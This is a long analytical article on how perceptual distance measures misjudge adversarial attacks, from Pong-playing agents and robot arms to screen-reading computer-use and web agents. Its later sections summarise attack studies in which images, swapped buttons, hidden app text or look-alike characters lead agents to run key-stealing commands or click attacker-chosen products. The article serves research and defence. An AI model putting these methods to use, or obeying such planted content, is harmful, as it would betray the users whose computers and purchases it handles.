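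The usual tests of a measure don't account for the size of the gap either. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) describes the common way to score measures such as LPIPS, which is to assume that everyone picks the picture with the better score. The prediction is the same whether the two distances differ by 1% or a hundredfold. Another common test is the Spearman correlation with people's ratings, which depends only on the ranking, as *Perceptually Optimized Image Rendering* (2017) points out. A measure could therefore pass both tests perfectly even if the ratios between its distances were meaningless.

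Establishing equal steps requires a different kind of question. In difference scaling, which *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) describes, people look at four pictures and say whether the first two differ more than the last two. A program then takes many such answers and finds the scale values that make them most likely. The resulting scale may hold only for the picture that people judged. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (Pastor, Krasula and colleagues, 2022) notes that scales from different source pictures are generally not comparable, and proposes an extension to make them so. Without this or a similar extension, steps measured on a photograph would not carry over to a Pong frame.

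Some measures do have units that refer to human judgements. Lecture slides in Saarland University's *Realistic Image Synthesis SS24* (2024) describe models of early vision that express visible differences in just noticeable differences. Zhao and colleagues list two others, ColorVideoVDP and PieAPP, that can predict how often people will choose one picture over another. A classical way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends on their scores a and b:

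P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If A leads by one point, people choose it 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 11 and 10. The ratio is 2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. So even on a scale fitted to people's choices, the ratio can be the wrong measure.

### Which side of the threshold?

Suppose people start to notice one kind of change to one kind of picture at a distance of 0.02. The table shows what they would notice for several pairs of attacks.

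| Attack A | Attack B | Ratio | What a viewer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Neither |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 10 | Both |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | Only B |
| 0.015 | 0.03 | 2 | Mostly B |

Only the twofold gap makes a difference to the viewer, though an automated detector might still tell the hundredfold pair apart. Even above the threshold, a large gap need not mean a difference in visibility. Sen and colleagues found two changes to a photograph that people noticed equally easily, although their ℓ1 norms differed 120-fold.

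Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, worked out the threshold for several measures. They took TID2013, a collection of distorted photographs rated by people, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Five observers then saw distorted pictures alongside the originals and had to pick the distorted one. Over 1,500 choices, they reached 75% correct, halfway between guessing and certainty, at a rating of 0.44.

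To convert that rating into each measure's own units, the researchers fitted a curve:

rating = a · dᵇ

Here d is the distance, and a and b are constants for each measure. They chose this form because ratings rise quickly for faint distortions and level off for strong ones. If b were 0.5, a tenfold gap in distance would mean only about a threefold gap in ratings. Solving for the distance at a rating of 0.44 gave a threshold of 0.017 for LPIPS with the VGG backbone.

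The LPIPS threshold of 0.017 doesn't match what people can see for some kinds of change. In ImageNet photographs, a rotation of about 0.15 degrees brought LPIPS to this threshold, but people needed 3.6 degrees to pick out the rotated photograph 75% of the time. A photograph can therefore be well past the threshold while people still struggle to pick out the rotated version. On small pictures of handwritten digits, LPIPS reached the threshold at 3.7 degrees, close to the human figure. None of the six measures in the study matched people on all the transformations.

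The 3-degree rotation in Pong is slightly below the 3.6 degrees in the human result, but people may notice it more easily than that figure suggests. This is because game frames often have long straight lines parallel to the edge of the screen, and because the observers had to identify the altered picture, which is harder than saying that the two differ.

In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) looked through the results of one attack and judged pictures with an LPIPS below 0.2 almost indistinguishable from the originals and those above it clearly altered. This is one person's impression of one attack, and the experiment used other backbones as well as VGG. Still, 0.2 is about twelve times 0.017, the other estimate of where visibility begins, so two attacks could differ tenfold in distance and both fall between the two estimates.

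The two distances in Pong appear to fall on opposite sides of the visibility threshold, since 0.0140 is below 0.017 and 0.6134 is above both estimates. But the 0.017 estimate applies to photographs and the VGG backbone. The Pong distances may have been measured with another backbone, for which 0.0140 could be above the threshold.

### What averaging hides

LPIPS averages over all the positions in a picture, so a strong change to a small area receives a low value. Suppose an attacker alters 0.1% of a screenshot, and the local distance there is 0.6. If nothing else changes, the distance for the whole screenshot is

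0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006

On a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels, 0.1% is a square about 46 pixels wide, roughly the size of an icon. Suppose another attack adds faint noise everywhere, with a local distance of 0.006. Its average is also 0.006, ten times that of the first attack, yet a viewer might miss the noise and notice the changed icon at once.

How the screenshot is cropped matters just as much. If someone crops it to a square twice as wide as the icon, the icon fills a quarter of the image and the distance becomes 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. That is 250 times the value for the full screenshot, for the same change. Real values would differ somewhat, because each position in the network's deeper layers responds to a wide area of the image, so a local change also affects positions outside the changed area.

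Averaging over time has the same effect. If an attacker alters one frame in an episode of 1,000 frames, and that frame has a distance of 0.6 from its original, the average for the episode is 0.0006. In an episode of 10,000 frames, the average is 0.00006, even though the altered frame is just as far from its original.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, observed that an attack on a game-playing agent is easier to carry out if the attacker can perturb frames less often. An attacker who switches from every frame to one frame in ten cuts the average distance across all frames tenfold without making any altered frame look more like the original. A single altered frame may be hard to notice because it appears for only a fraction of a second, but LPIPS does not account for duration. Altering fewer frames cannot explain the gap in Pong, because Korkmaz perturbed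 every frame.

The Lightning AI version of LPIPS also averages the distance over all the pairs of pictures it receives, so a few obvious changes may have little effect on the result when many others are faint.

### Comparing an attack with harmless changes

Without a reliable threshold, we can judge a distance by comparing it with the distance of a familiar, harmless change to the same pictures. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) give two such distances in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, a study of models that answer questions about pictures. A system that uses such a model may pass a question to a person if the model's confidence is low.

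The attack changes each value in the picture by up to 8/255 and must leave the model's answer unchanged. It lowers the model's confidence when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong, so that the system rejects good answers and accepts bad ones. The researchers tested four models on three sets of 1,000 questions and measured LPIPS with AlexNet.

| Change to the picture | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
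|---|---|---|
| Saving it again as a near-lossless JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's distance is eleven times that of an ordinary JPEG file but smaller than that of a two-pixel crop, so a writer could make the attack seem conspicuous or subtle by choosing which comparison to report. With SSIM, the attack's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is only about three times the JPEG's (0.108 against 0.033), while the crop's is nearly three times the attack's. SSIM handles movement badly, so its low score for the crop is not good evidence that people would notice the crop.

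Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small but make "no claim of invisibility", and say it is visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures. The distance averages 0.067 but varies widely, reaching 0.385 for one picture.

*RAID* shows how much the distance can vary under a single attack. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the distance over *RAID*'s attacked pictures at three ℓ∞ budgets.

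| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplies the mean LPIPS by 2.7, but doubling the budget again multiplies the mean by only 1.7. A given ratio of distances therefore does not correspond to a fixed ratio of pixel changes. Distances also vary widely between pictures, even with the same attack and budget. At 8/255, one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 0.02 to 0.16, an eightfold range. A tenfold gap between two example pictures could therefore come from the pictures alone.

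The paper does not call its perturbations imperceptible at any of the three budgets, although its lowest mean distance, 0.09, is below many of the values in papers that do use the word. It says the two larger budgets cause "clearly measurable structural changes".

A harmless perturbation can also serve as a reference to check whether an attack has inflated the distance by disturbing the network inside LPIPS. Bezirganyan computed perturbations that made a VGG classifier mislabel pictures, then added each one to other pictures. The noise looked much the same on those pictures but seldom fooled the classifier. In one test with PGD, the error rate was 99% for the attacked pictures and 7% for the others.

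If LPIPS depended only on how the noise looked, both sets should have had similar distances. The average shift between the two sets of scores was only 0.005 with AlexNet, but 0.181 with VGG, the network under attack. A different kind of attack, which limits how far brightness moves across the picture, produced a shift of 0.157 even with AlexNet. Bezirganyan concludes that LPIPS cannot fairly compare different kinds of attack and that researchers still need to ask people. Bezirganyan also acknowledges that noise made for one picture may be easier or harder to see on another, which weakens the test.

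### Rules for reading a reported gap

1. Check that both values come from the same backbone, weights, image size and formula. If they do not, recompute them from the images before taking a ratio.
2. Take the square root of both values. If the argument needs the Pong ratio to be 44 and fails at 6.6, it depends on the choice of formula.
3. Look for a threshold measured with people, on the same kind of picture and the same kind of change. If there is none, use the gap only to rank the attacks.
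4. Find out how much of each picture and how many frames the attacker altered. Ask for the distance within the altered area and for the highest value in the episode, as well as the averages.
5. Compare the gap with the spread between pictures under one attack. Averages over many pictures can support a claim about attacks in general, but two hand-picked examples cannot.
6. Measure at least two harmless changes on the same pictures, because a single reference can make the same attack look either large or small.
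7. If the attacks are of different kinds, transplant each perturbation to other pictures and see whether the distance changes. If it changes a lot, rank the attacks by a test with viewers instead.

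## Why can equal distances lead to very different behaviour?

A perceptual distance does not account for the task, the moment in the episode, or the policy that receives the image, although all three affect how much damage a perturbation does. Two perturbations at the same distance can therefore have very different effects. Conversely, in Korkmaz's Pong experiments, two perturbations whose distances differed by a factor of 44 had almost the same impact.

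*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a paper on attacks against trained agents, divides an attack's effect into two stages. The effect of an altered observation on the return depends on both the policy network and the environment, whereas the effect of a changed policy depends only on the environment. To do damage, a perturbation must change the agent's actions, and the new actions must lower the return.

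### When does the action change?

For agents that take the action with the highest value, such as Korkmaz's, the decision margin is the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Suppose that in one Pong frame the agent values "up" at 0.50 and "down" at 0.44, a margin of 0.06. A perturbation that lowers "up" by 0.02 and raises "down" by 0.02 leaves "up" ahead, at 0.48 against 0.46. If both shifts are twice as large, "down" wins by 0.48 to 0.46 and the paddle moves the wrong way. In general, action b overtakes the preferred action a* when

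ΔQ(b) − ΔQ(a*) > Q(s, a*) − Q(s, b)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in the original frame s, and ΔQ is how much the perturbation changes that value. In a frame where "up" leads by 0.60, the same shifts would leave "up" as the highest-valued action.

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose an agent scores "up" 0.06 higher than "down", and this lead changes by twice the change in one pixel minus twice the change in another. If both pixels become 0.03 brighter, the effects cancel. If the first becomes 0.03 darker and the second 0.03 brighter, the lead falls by 0.12, so "down" now scores higher. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm, ℓ2 norm and PSNR.

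A Lipschitz bound limits how far the values can move in the worst case. It is a constant K such that, for any two frames,

‖Q(ŝ) − Q(s)‖∞ ≤ K · ‖ŝ − s‖∞

If no pixel changes by more than ε, no action's value changes by more than Kε. The best action can lose at most Kε and another can gain at most Kε, so the agent's choice cannot change while the margin between the top two actions is larger than 2Kε.

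For an ordinary network, the simplest way to find K is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the result can be very large. Three layers with a constant of 10 each give K = 1,000. With ε = 5/255, the margin must then be above 39 for the bound to guarantee that the action stays the same, even if the agent's values never exceed 1. The true change in those values is usually far smaller than the bound, because a single perturbation is unlikely to have the largest possible effect in every layer.

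*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem with SortRL, an agent built from layers that keep K at 1. A margin of 0.04 then guarantees that the action won't change at 5/255. The table compares SortRL with other agents under PGD in Pong, where 21 is the best score and −21 the worst. The second column shows the share of actions proven not to change at 1/255.

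| Agent | Guaranteed actions | Score at 1/255 | Score at 3/255 | Score at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (ordinary) | 0% | −21 | −21 | −20.85 |
| A3C (ordinary) | 0% | 21 | 21 | −17.85 |
| SA-DQN | 100% | 21 | 21 | −19.75 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 89.5% | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| SortRL | 100% | 21 | 21 | 21 |

At a perturbation budget of 3/255, one ordinary agent lost every point and the other lost none. The two were trained differently. DQN learns the value of each action, while A3C learns a probability for each. PGD also computed a separate perturbation for each agent, so they received different images under the same budget.

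In the A3C row, none of the agent's actions was certified at 1/255, yet it kept a perfect score under PGD at 3/255. A missing guarantee therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an attack will lower the score. PGD may have failed to find the most harmful perturbation, or the actions it changed may not have mattered. The SA-DQN agent had a guarantee for every action at 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255, where the guarantee no longer applied.

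A similar bound for LPIPS would need a constant K such that no action's value changes by more than K times the LPIPS distance. No such constant exists if two frames have an LPIPS distance of 0 but the agent values its actions differently in each.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over an episode. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step, and the steps are independent, its chance of failing within 100 steps is

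1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

With a chance of 0.1% per step, it is about 10%. On single images, error rates of 0.1% and 1% would both look negligible.

If the agent can recover from a single mistake and fails only after two in a row, the same 1% chance of a mistake per step gives about a 1% risk of failure over 100 steps, down from 63%. Real mistakes are seldom independent, though. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a perturbation that works on one often works on the next. An early mistake can also put the agent in a situation it rarely met in training, where it is more likely to make another.

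When an attacker alters frames can matter more than how many are altered. The first attacks on trained agents, by Huang and colleagues, altered every frame. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues altered a frame only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. In their Pong example, a small perturbation at step 84, with the ball close to the paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and miss. A perturbation at step 25, with the ball far away, had no effect on the score. Across five Atari games, altering about 25% of the frames did as much damage as altering all of them.

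*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* contains a more direct comparison, between two attacks in Pong that changed no pixel by more than 0.001. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, did little harm. Altering about 120 frames in which the agent expected a high future reward, usually because it was close to scoring, was very effective. The average distance over the episode would be almost the same for both attacks, and if anything slightly lower for the more damaging one.

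Three years later, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cut the number of altered steps much further in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They predicted where each possible mistake would lead a few steps later, and attacked only when the predicted damage was large. Two altered steps were enough to make the agent miss the ball in Pong or Breakout, while the timing rule of Lin and colleagues needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. In the driving simulator TORCS, a single altered step usually made the car crash or lose control, while the older rule needed about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode.

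The driving experiment also showed that a strong preference does not always mark a critical moment. The older rule tended to pick straight stretches of road, where the agent was earning the most reward and therefore strongly preferred one action. But a steering error did more harm near a corner, where the car was less stable.

A well-trained agent often has the widest margins between the values of its actions at the moments that matter most. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, one action is far better than the others, so changing the agent's choice takes a larger shift in values. When the ball is far away, the actions are almost equally good, so a tiny perturbation can change the choice without reducing the reward. Counting how many actions a perturbation changes can therefore exaggerate the damage.

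Even the largest distance in an episode doesn't show when the perturbation occurred, because the perturbations at steps 25 and 84 could be equally distant from their originals.

Long sequences can also work against the attacker. If an attack needs the agent to take four particular actions in a row, and succeeds 80% of the time at each, it succeeds overall only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Lin and colleagues tried to steer agents into a chosen game state in five games. In three of them, they succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps ahead. They did worse in the other two, which had several randomly moving enemies, because the attack predicted future frames less accurately.

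### Measuring the change in the policy

A perturbed image causes damage through the actions the policy chooses, so some researchers measure how much the perturbation changes the policy's output. For agents that sample their actions at random, this means comparing the probabilities of each action before and after the perturbation.

Nie and colleagues give a bound of this kind. It uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

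largest loss of return ≤ α · √(largest KL divergence)

α = √2 · (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) · R

R is the largest reward, positive or negative, the agent can receive in one step. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits for it.

The bound holds for every environment, but it can be too loose to be useful. For example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, α is about 14,000. Moving an agent from a 50:50 choice to 52:48 gives a KL divergence of 0.0008, for which the bound allows a loss of about 400. But the return always lies between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200 anyway.

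Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, used another measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, as the target of an attack. For a policy π, an original observation s and an altered one s*, it is

D = −ln ∫ √(π(a | s*) · π(a | s)) da

The integral measures the overlap between the two sets of probabilities, and it becomes a sum when there is a short list of actions. If the probabilities of "up" and "down" change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.99 and the distance is 0.01. If they instead swap to 0.1 and 0.9, the overlap is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51.

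Most earlier attacks tried to change a single action, either the most likely one or one drawn at random. In tasks such as steering, the agent can then choose a neighbouring action that is nearly as good. Duan and colleagues tried to shift the probabilities of all actions at once. They tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal, drive in a circle or press buttons. The car received readings from lidar and other sensors rather than pictures, so a perceptual distance would not apply. Every attack could change each reading by up to 0.1.

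On the circle task, the car earned a reward of 42.1 without an attack, 40.9 under PGD and 33.5 under the new attack. With the same budget, the new attack therefore reduced the reward about seven times as much as PGD did. Its advantage over the best existing method, TPGD, was much smaller, since TPGD lowered the reward to 33.8. On the goal task, the difference between the new attack and TPGD was within the variation between experiments.

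These results suggest that the shift in the policy is a better guide to damage than the size of the input change. How good a guide is unclear, because the paper does not compare the shift with the lost reward for each attack. Measuring the shift also doesn't account for when it happens. When the Pong ball is far away, the probabilities of "up" and "down" could swap completely without the agent losing a point.

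### Robot arms under one fixed perturbation

Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues computed a single perturbation in advance and added it to every frame. It changed no value by more than 0.01, but reduced agents' return in three Atari games by up to 100%.

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on simulated robot arms trained on human demonstrations. The tasks were to lift a cube (Lift), move a drink can into a bin (Can), and fit a square nut over a rod (Square). The budget was 16/256 for every policy and task, about twice the usual 8/255, so the change may well have been visible. Each cell gives the success rate over 150 attempts, first without the attack and then with it.

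| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

The effect of the attack depended heavily on the task. Diffusion Policy, which produces a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, still lifted the cube in about half the attempts but never delivered the can. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' different margins for error, since a slightly wrong movement can still lift a cube but will not fit a nut over a rod. The cube-lifting figures are uncertain because success under attack varied widely between the three sets of 50 attempts.

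The effect also depended on the policy. On Lift, the same budget cut LSTM-GMM's success rate from 95% to 0%, but IBC's only from 76% to 69%. IBC's results on the other two tasks don't measure its robustness, because it rarely succeeded at them even without the attack.

In these tests, the researchers computed a new perturbation for each policy. In another test, they computed perturbations for Diffusion Policy on the Can task and gave those same perturbations to other policies. A separately trained copy of Diffusion Policy then succeeded in 0% of attempts, Vanilla BC in 1%, LSTM-GMM in 11% and VQ-BeT in 50%. The policies reacted differently even though they all process images with the same type of network.

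Random noise with the same limit left Diffusion Policy at 99% on Can and 96% on Square, which supports the point about direction. Most random values fall well below the limit, so the noise probably has a smaller ℓ2 norm than the computed perturbation, which makes it look slightly less harmful than it would at equal norm. LSTM-GMM was an exception, as noise alone brought it down to 41% on Lift.

### From a model's words to a changed computer

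Computer-use agents add more stages between the image and the damage. The agent passes a screenshot to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. A program called a parser turns that text into a mouse or keyboard action, which the computer carries out.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured an attack separately at three of these stages. While the agent worked on a harmless task, they placed an altered 700 × 500 pixel picture on web pages they controlled. They wanted to make the agent open a terminal and run a command, such as one that copied a private key or stopped a service. They ran 600 cases, 120 for each of five openly available models, and changed no pixel value by more than about 32/255.

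The model produced the exact target text in 84.5% of cases. The parser recognised the intended action in 47.0%. The file, setting or service changed in 20.3%, which is the attack's end-to-end success rate. Measuring only the model's text would have made the attack look about four times as successful as it was.

| Model | Target text | Valid action | Intended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
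| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS produced the target text every time but never caused the intended harm, because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page instead of acting. Liu and colleagues describe the first measurement as offline and the other two as online, so part of the first drop may come from the browser, which crops and compresses the picture before the model receives it.

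Position had an even sharper effect. In a separate test, the altered picture produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts when it was at the place on the page the researchers had computed it for. When they moved it to eight other places, it failed in all 96 attempts. Moving the picture does not change its perceptual distance from the unaltered version, and would hardly change the distance for the whole screenshot.

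*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that shop and book on websites. The attacker controls one picture, such as a product photograph, and wants the agent to choose that product. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the product, and they used only tasks in which the agent would otherwise have chosen something else.

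One experiment used test pages with four pictures of equal size, one of them altered by up to 16/255. The attack's average success rate over five models was 62.8% when the altered picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Each size had its own newly computed perturbation, so these figures do not show what happens when a page enlarges an existing one.

Whether the three attacks were equally far from the original depends on the measure. They all have the same ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 norm over the whole screenshot grows with the square root of the altered area, so it would be about 2.2 times as large at 10% as at 2%. An average such as LPIPS would grow roughly fivefold if the distance within the picture stayed the same. Detecting the difference in area would therefore require a distance for the whole screenshot rather than for the picture alone.

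The size of the perturbation also mattered. On shopping tasks, the attack succeeded 73.2% of the time with a budget of 8/255, 93.8% with 16/255, and 98.9% with 32/255. But at a fixed budget of 16/255, the purpose of the perturbation made a much larger difference. Against an agent called SeeAct, an attack computed to change the model's stated reasoning succeeded 14.5% of the time, one aimed at a fixed command 16.7%, and the new attack, aimed at the click itself, 90.0%. Han and colleagues adapted the two older attacks to these tasks, so part of the gap may reflect how well the adaptations worked.

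The researchers also gave the altered pictures to models they had not attacked. Closely related models chose the attacker's product in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases, but models from different families did so in only 4.5% to 23.8%. The perturbations still made each of the models from different families rate the attacker's command as more likely, but usually not by enough to change the click. The decision margin predicts this pattern, because a perturbation can shift the values towards another action without closing the gap.

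One wrong click usually decided the outcome. SeeAct chose the attacker's product at the attacked step in 90.0% of cases, and went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the remaining runs stopped at a login page, a pop-up or a loading error, and the agent changed course in only about a tenth of them. In *AgentHijack*, far more of the attacks that produced the intended text failed to produce the final consequence, probably because the agents had to open a terminal and type an exact command. A shopping agent that has picked the wrong product only has to carry on with its ordinary task. Both studies used fairly small open models, so the success rates may not carry over to the strongest agents of 2026.

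## What does the distance miss when agents read screens, web pages and text?

If we infer from a low perceptual distance that users won't notice an attack on a screen-reading agent, we assume that they have a clean version to compare with, that they receive the same input as the agent, and that a change can get past them only if they don't notice it. All three assumptions can fail when agents work on live screens and web pages.

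### Users have no clean copy

Someone shopping online has no untouched version of a page to compare it with. Remembering an earlier visit helps little, because the page keeps changing. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two consecutive searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. The same product picture appears in different places, next to different products and banners. The distance between the two pages would be large even if nobody had attacked either.

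A visible change can therefore pass if it looks like an ordinary part of the page. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, tested such changes by adding icons from real interfaces to 885 screenshots of phones, computers and websites. The models had to click a particular button, and the attack succeeded if they clicked anywhere else. The icons could overlap the button only slightly, so it stayed in view. The table compares random icons with icons that a search program chose because they misled one of the models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

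| Model | Missed the button, random icons | Missed the button, chosen icons |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23% | 52% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 22% |

The number of icons matches only roughly between the two columns, but the kind of change is the same. LPIPS and SSIM would respond to the icons' size, colours and edges, but not to whether one of them could be mistaken for the button the agent is looking for, because they compare the clean and altered screenshots rather than objects within one screenshot. Resemblance to the button mattered a great deal. In pilot tests with added icons that looked nothing like the button, the model still clicked within 1% of the screen's diagonal from the button's centre in over 95% of attempts.

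Yang and colleagues call the added icons "perceptually indistinguishable from genuine interface components", but they don't report testing this on people. Each icon came from a genuine interface, but not necessarily the one it was added to, and a phone icon might look odd on a desktop toolbar. The search could also add as many as three icons in each of five rounds, so some screens may have looked cluttered. It would be useful to ask people whether the whole screen looks normal.

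*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ScreenSwap, an attack in which malicious software swaps the pictures of two buttons in a screenshot before the model receives it. The attack adds nothing new to the screen. In the paper's example, a security dashboard has one button for acknowledging an alert and another for resetting credentials. A model that tries to acknowledge the alert would click where the real screen has the reset button.

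The buttons measure 260 × 38 and 260 × 40 pixels on a screen of 1024 × 768, so the swap changes at most 2.6% of the pixels:

(260 × 38 + 260 × 40) / (1024 × 768) = 0.026

If an attacker swapped genuine buttons on a screen, the distance would stay low because it is averaged over the whole screen. The fonts and borders would also look right, because the buttons are genuine. But a routine click would then cause a security breach.

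In this case the user's display shows a clean original, but the model never receives it. A program with access to both pictures could detect the swap by checking whether they are identical, without computing a perceptual distance.

In the demonstration, Liu and colleagues themselves clicked where they expected a model to click, and the dialog for resetting credentials opened. Because they did not use a model, this shows what a wrong click would do, but not how often a model would make it. They describe the altered screenshot as visually indistinguishable from a genuine one, again without testing this on people.

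They also built a safeguard that compares a picture of the clicked button with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons. It recognised the reset button, but in 20 further scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the picture comparison missed every dangerous click because the buttons looked the same in harmful and harmless cases. A second check, of the agent's stated reason for clicking, caught all of them. However, the researchers wrote these scenarios so that the stated reason revealed the danger, and an agent under attack might state a harmless one.

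### Users and agents receive different inputs

ScreenSwap requires malicious software between the screen and the model. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, show that a phone app can create a similar gap by itself. They tried three places for misleading content:

| Place | What the user sees | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility text, which describes buttons for screen-reading software | Almost nothing new | Misleading text |
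| Behind the front camera | Content that the camera partly hides | The full content, in the screenshot |
| Faint text on a similar background | Text that is hard to notice | The same text, in the screenshot |

A distance between the clean and altered screenshots has a different fault in each case. It misses nearly all of the change in accessibility text, which is not in the picture. It counts pixels that the camera hides from the user. For the faint text, it compares pictures that the user could see, but it doesn't account for whether anyone would look at that part of the screen.

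Li and colleagues tested whether the attack could make five agents press a decoy button, using 546 tasks in 13 apps. When the researchers altered the agents' input directly, the agents chose the decoy as their first action in 77.4% of cases. When they built the changes into working apps, the agents pressed the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of cases. For AppAgent, which works only from screenshots, this second rate ranged from 56% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task.

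Li and colleagues also tested whether people notice the faint text. They showed screenshots of one app to 186 participants, and nine more used the app on their own phones. None of the 195 noticed the text without a hint. If 1.5% of people would normally notice it, there would be only about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 195 did (0.985¹⁹⁵), so the true share is probably below 1.5%, at least for this app.

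The answers changed once the researchers told people where to look. Of the 186 people with screenshots, 37.1% still couldn't see the text, and about 21.5% could see it only after raising the brightness or zooming in. Many of the others could presumably see it unaided. A side-by-side comparison would have made this text seem much more noticeable than it was in ordinary use.

The text differed from its background by 12 steps out of 255 in each colour value, more than the conventional attack budget of eight. People did not notice it because of how faint it was, where it was and what they were doing. The test did not cover the other two hiding places.

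### The resolution changes the distance

An agent may shrink a screenshot before passing it to its model. Yang and colleagues reduced landscape screenshots to 1280 × 720 pixels for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but kept them at their original size for UI-Venus-1.5. The perceptual distance of the same screen change can therefore differ between the user's display and each model's input.

Suppose a program halves a picture's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. The table shows how this affects three changes that start with the same PSNR.

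| Change at full size | PSNR at full size | PSNR after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 8/255 brighter | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
| Each pixel 8/255 brighter or darker at random | 30.1 dB | about 36 dB |
| Pixels 8/255 brighter and darker in a chequerboard pattern | 30.1 dB | No difference left |

The even brightening survives because the average of four equally brighter pixels is brighter by the same amount. Random noise partly cancels, and the chequerboard cancels completely. If the program instead keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other three, a change that affects only the kept pixels looks larger after halving than before.

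A distance meant to show what a user could see should use the picture at the size the user sees. A distance computed at the model's input size describes the change that reached the model. The recommended SSIM procedure may use neither size, because it first shrinks large pictures to a shorter side of about 256 pixels. It shrinks a 3239 × 2159 pixel screenshot about eightfold in each direction, which can remove fine noise and make small labels unreadable.

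Resolution may also affect whether the attack works. Li and colleagues found that small models such as Gemma 4 E4B often ignored the faint text, and suggested that stronger shrinking or compression may have blurred it.

### Text can look identical and still differ

Some agents read the underlying text of a page instead of a screenshot, or as well as one. Computers store each character as a number, and characters with different numbers can look the same. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) gives the example of the Latin and Cyrillic letters x (U+0078 and U+0445). *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models read program code, also describes characters that display nothing.

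If two versions of a sentence contain different characters but produce the same pixels, their LPIPS distance is 0 and their SSIM is 1. The difference has no effect on an agent that works only from screenshots, because it receives the same image. An agent that reads the text receives the different characters, and an unexpected character changes the tokens, or short pieces, into which its model divides the text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, explains that a word can be split into the wrong tokens or replaced by a general marker for unknown text. In its experiments, such changes often hid names and main verbs from the system.

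Some pairs of characters are similar but not identical, and their visual distance depends on the font. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of characters, publishes one list of characters meant to share a shape and another of characters people commonly confuse.

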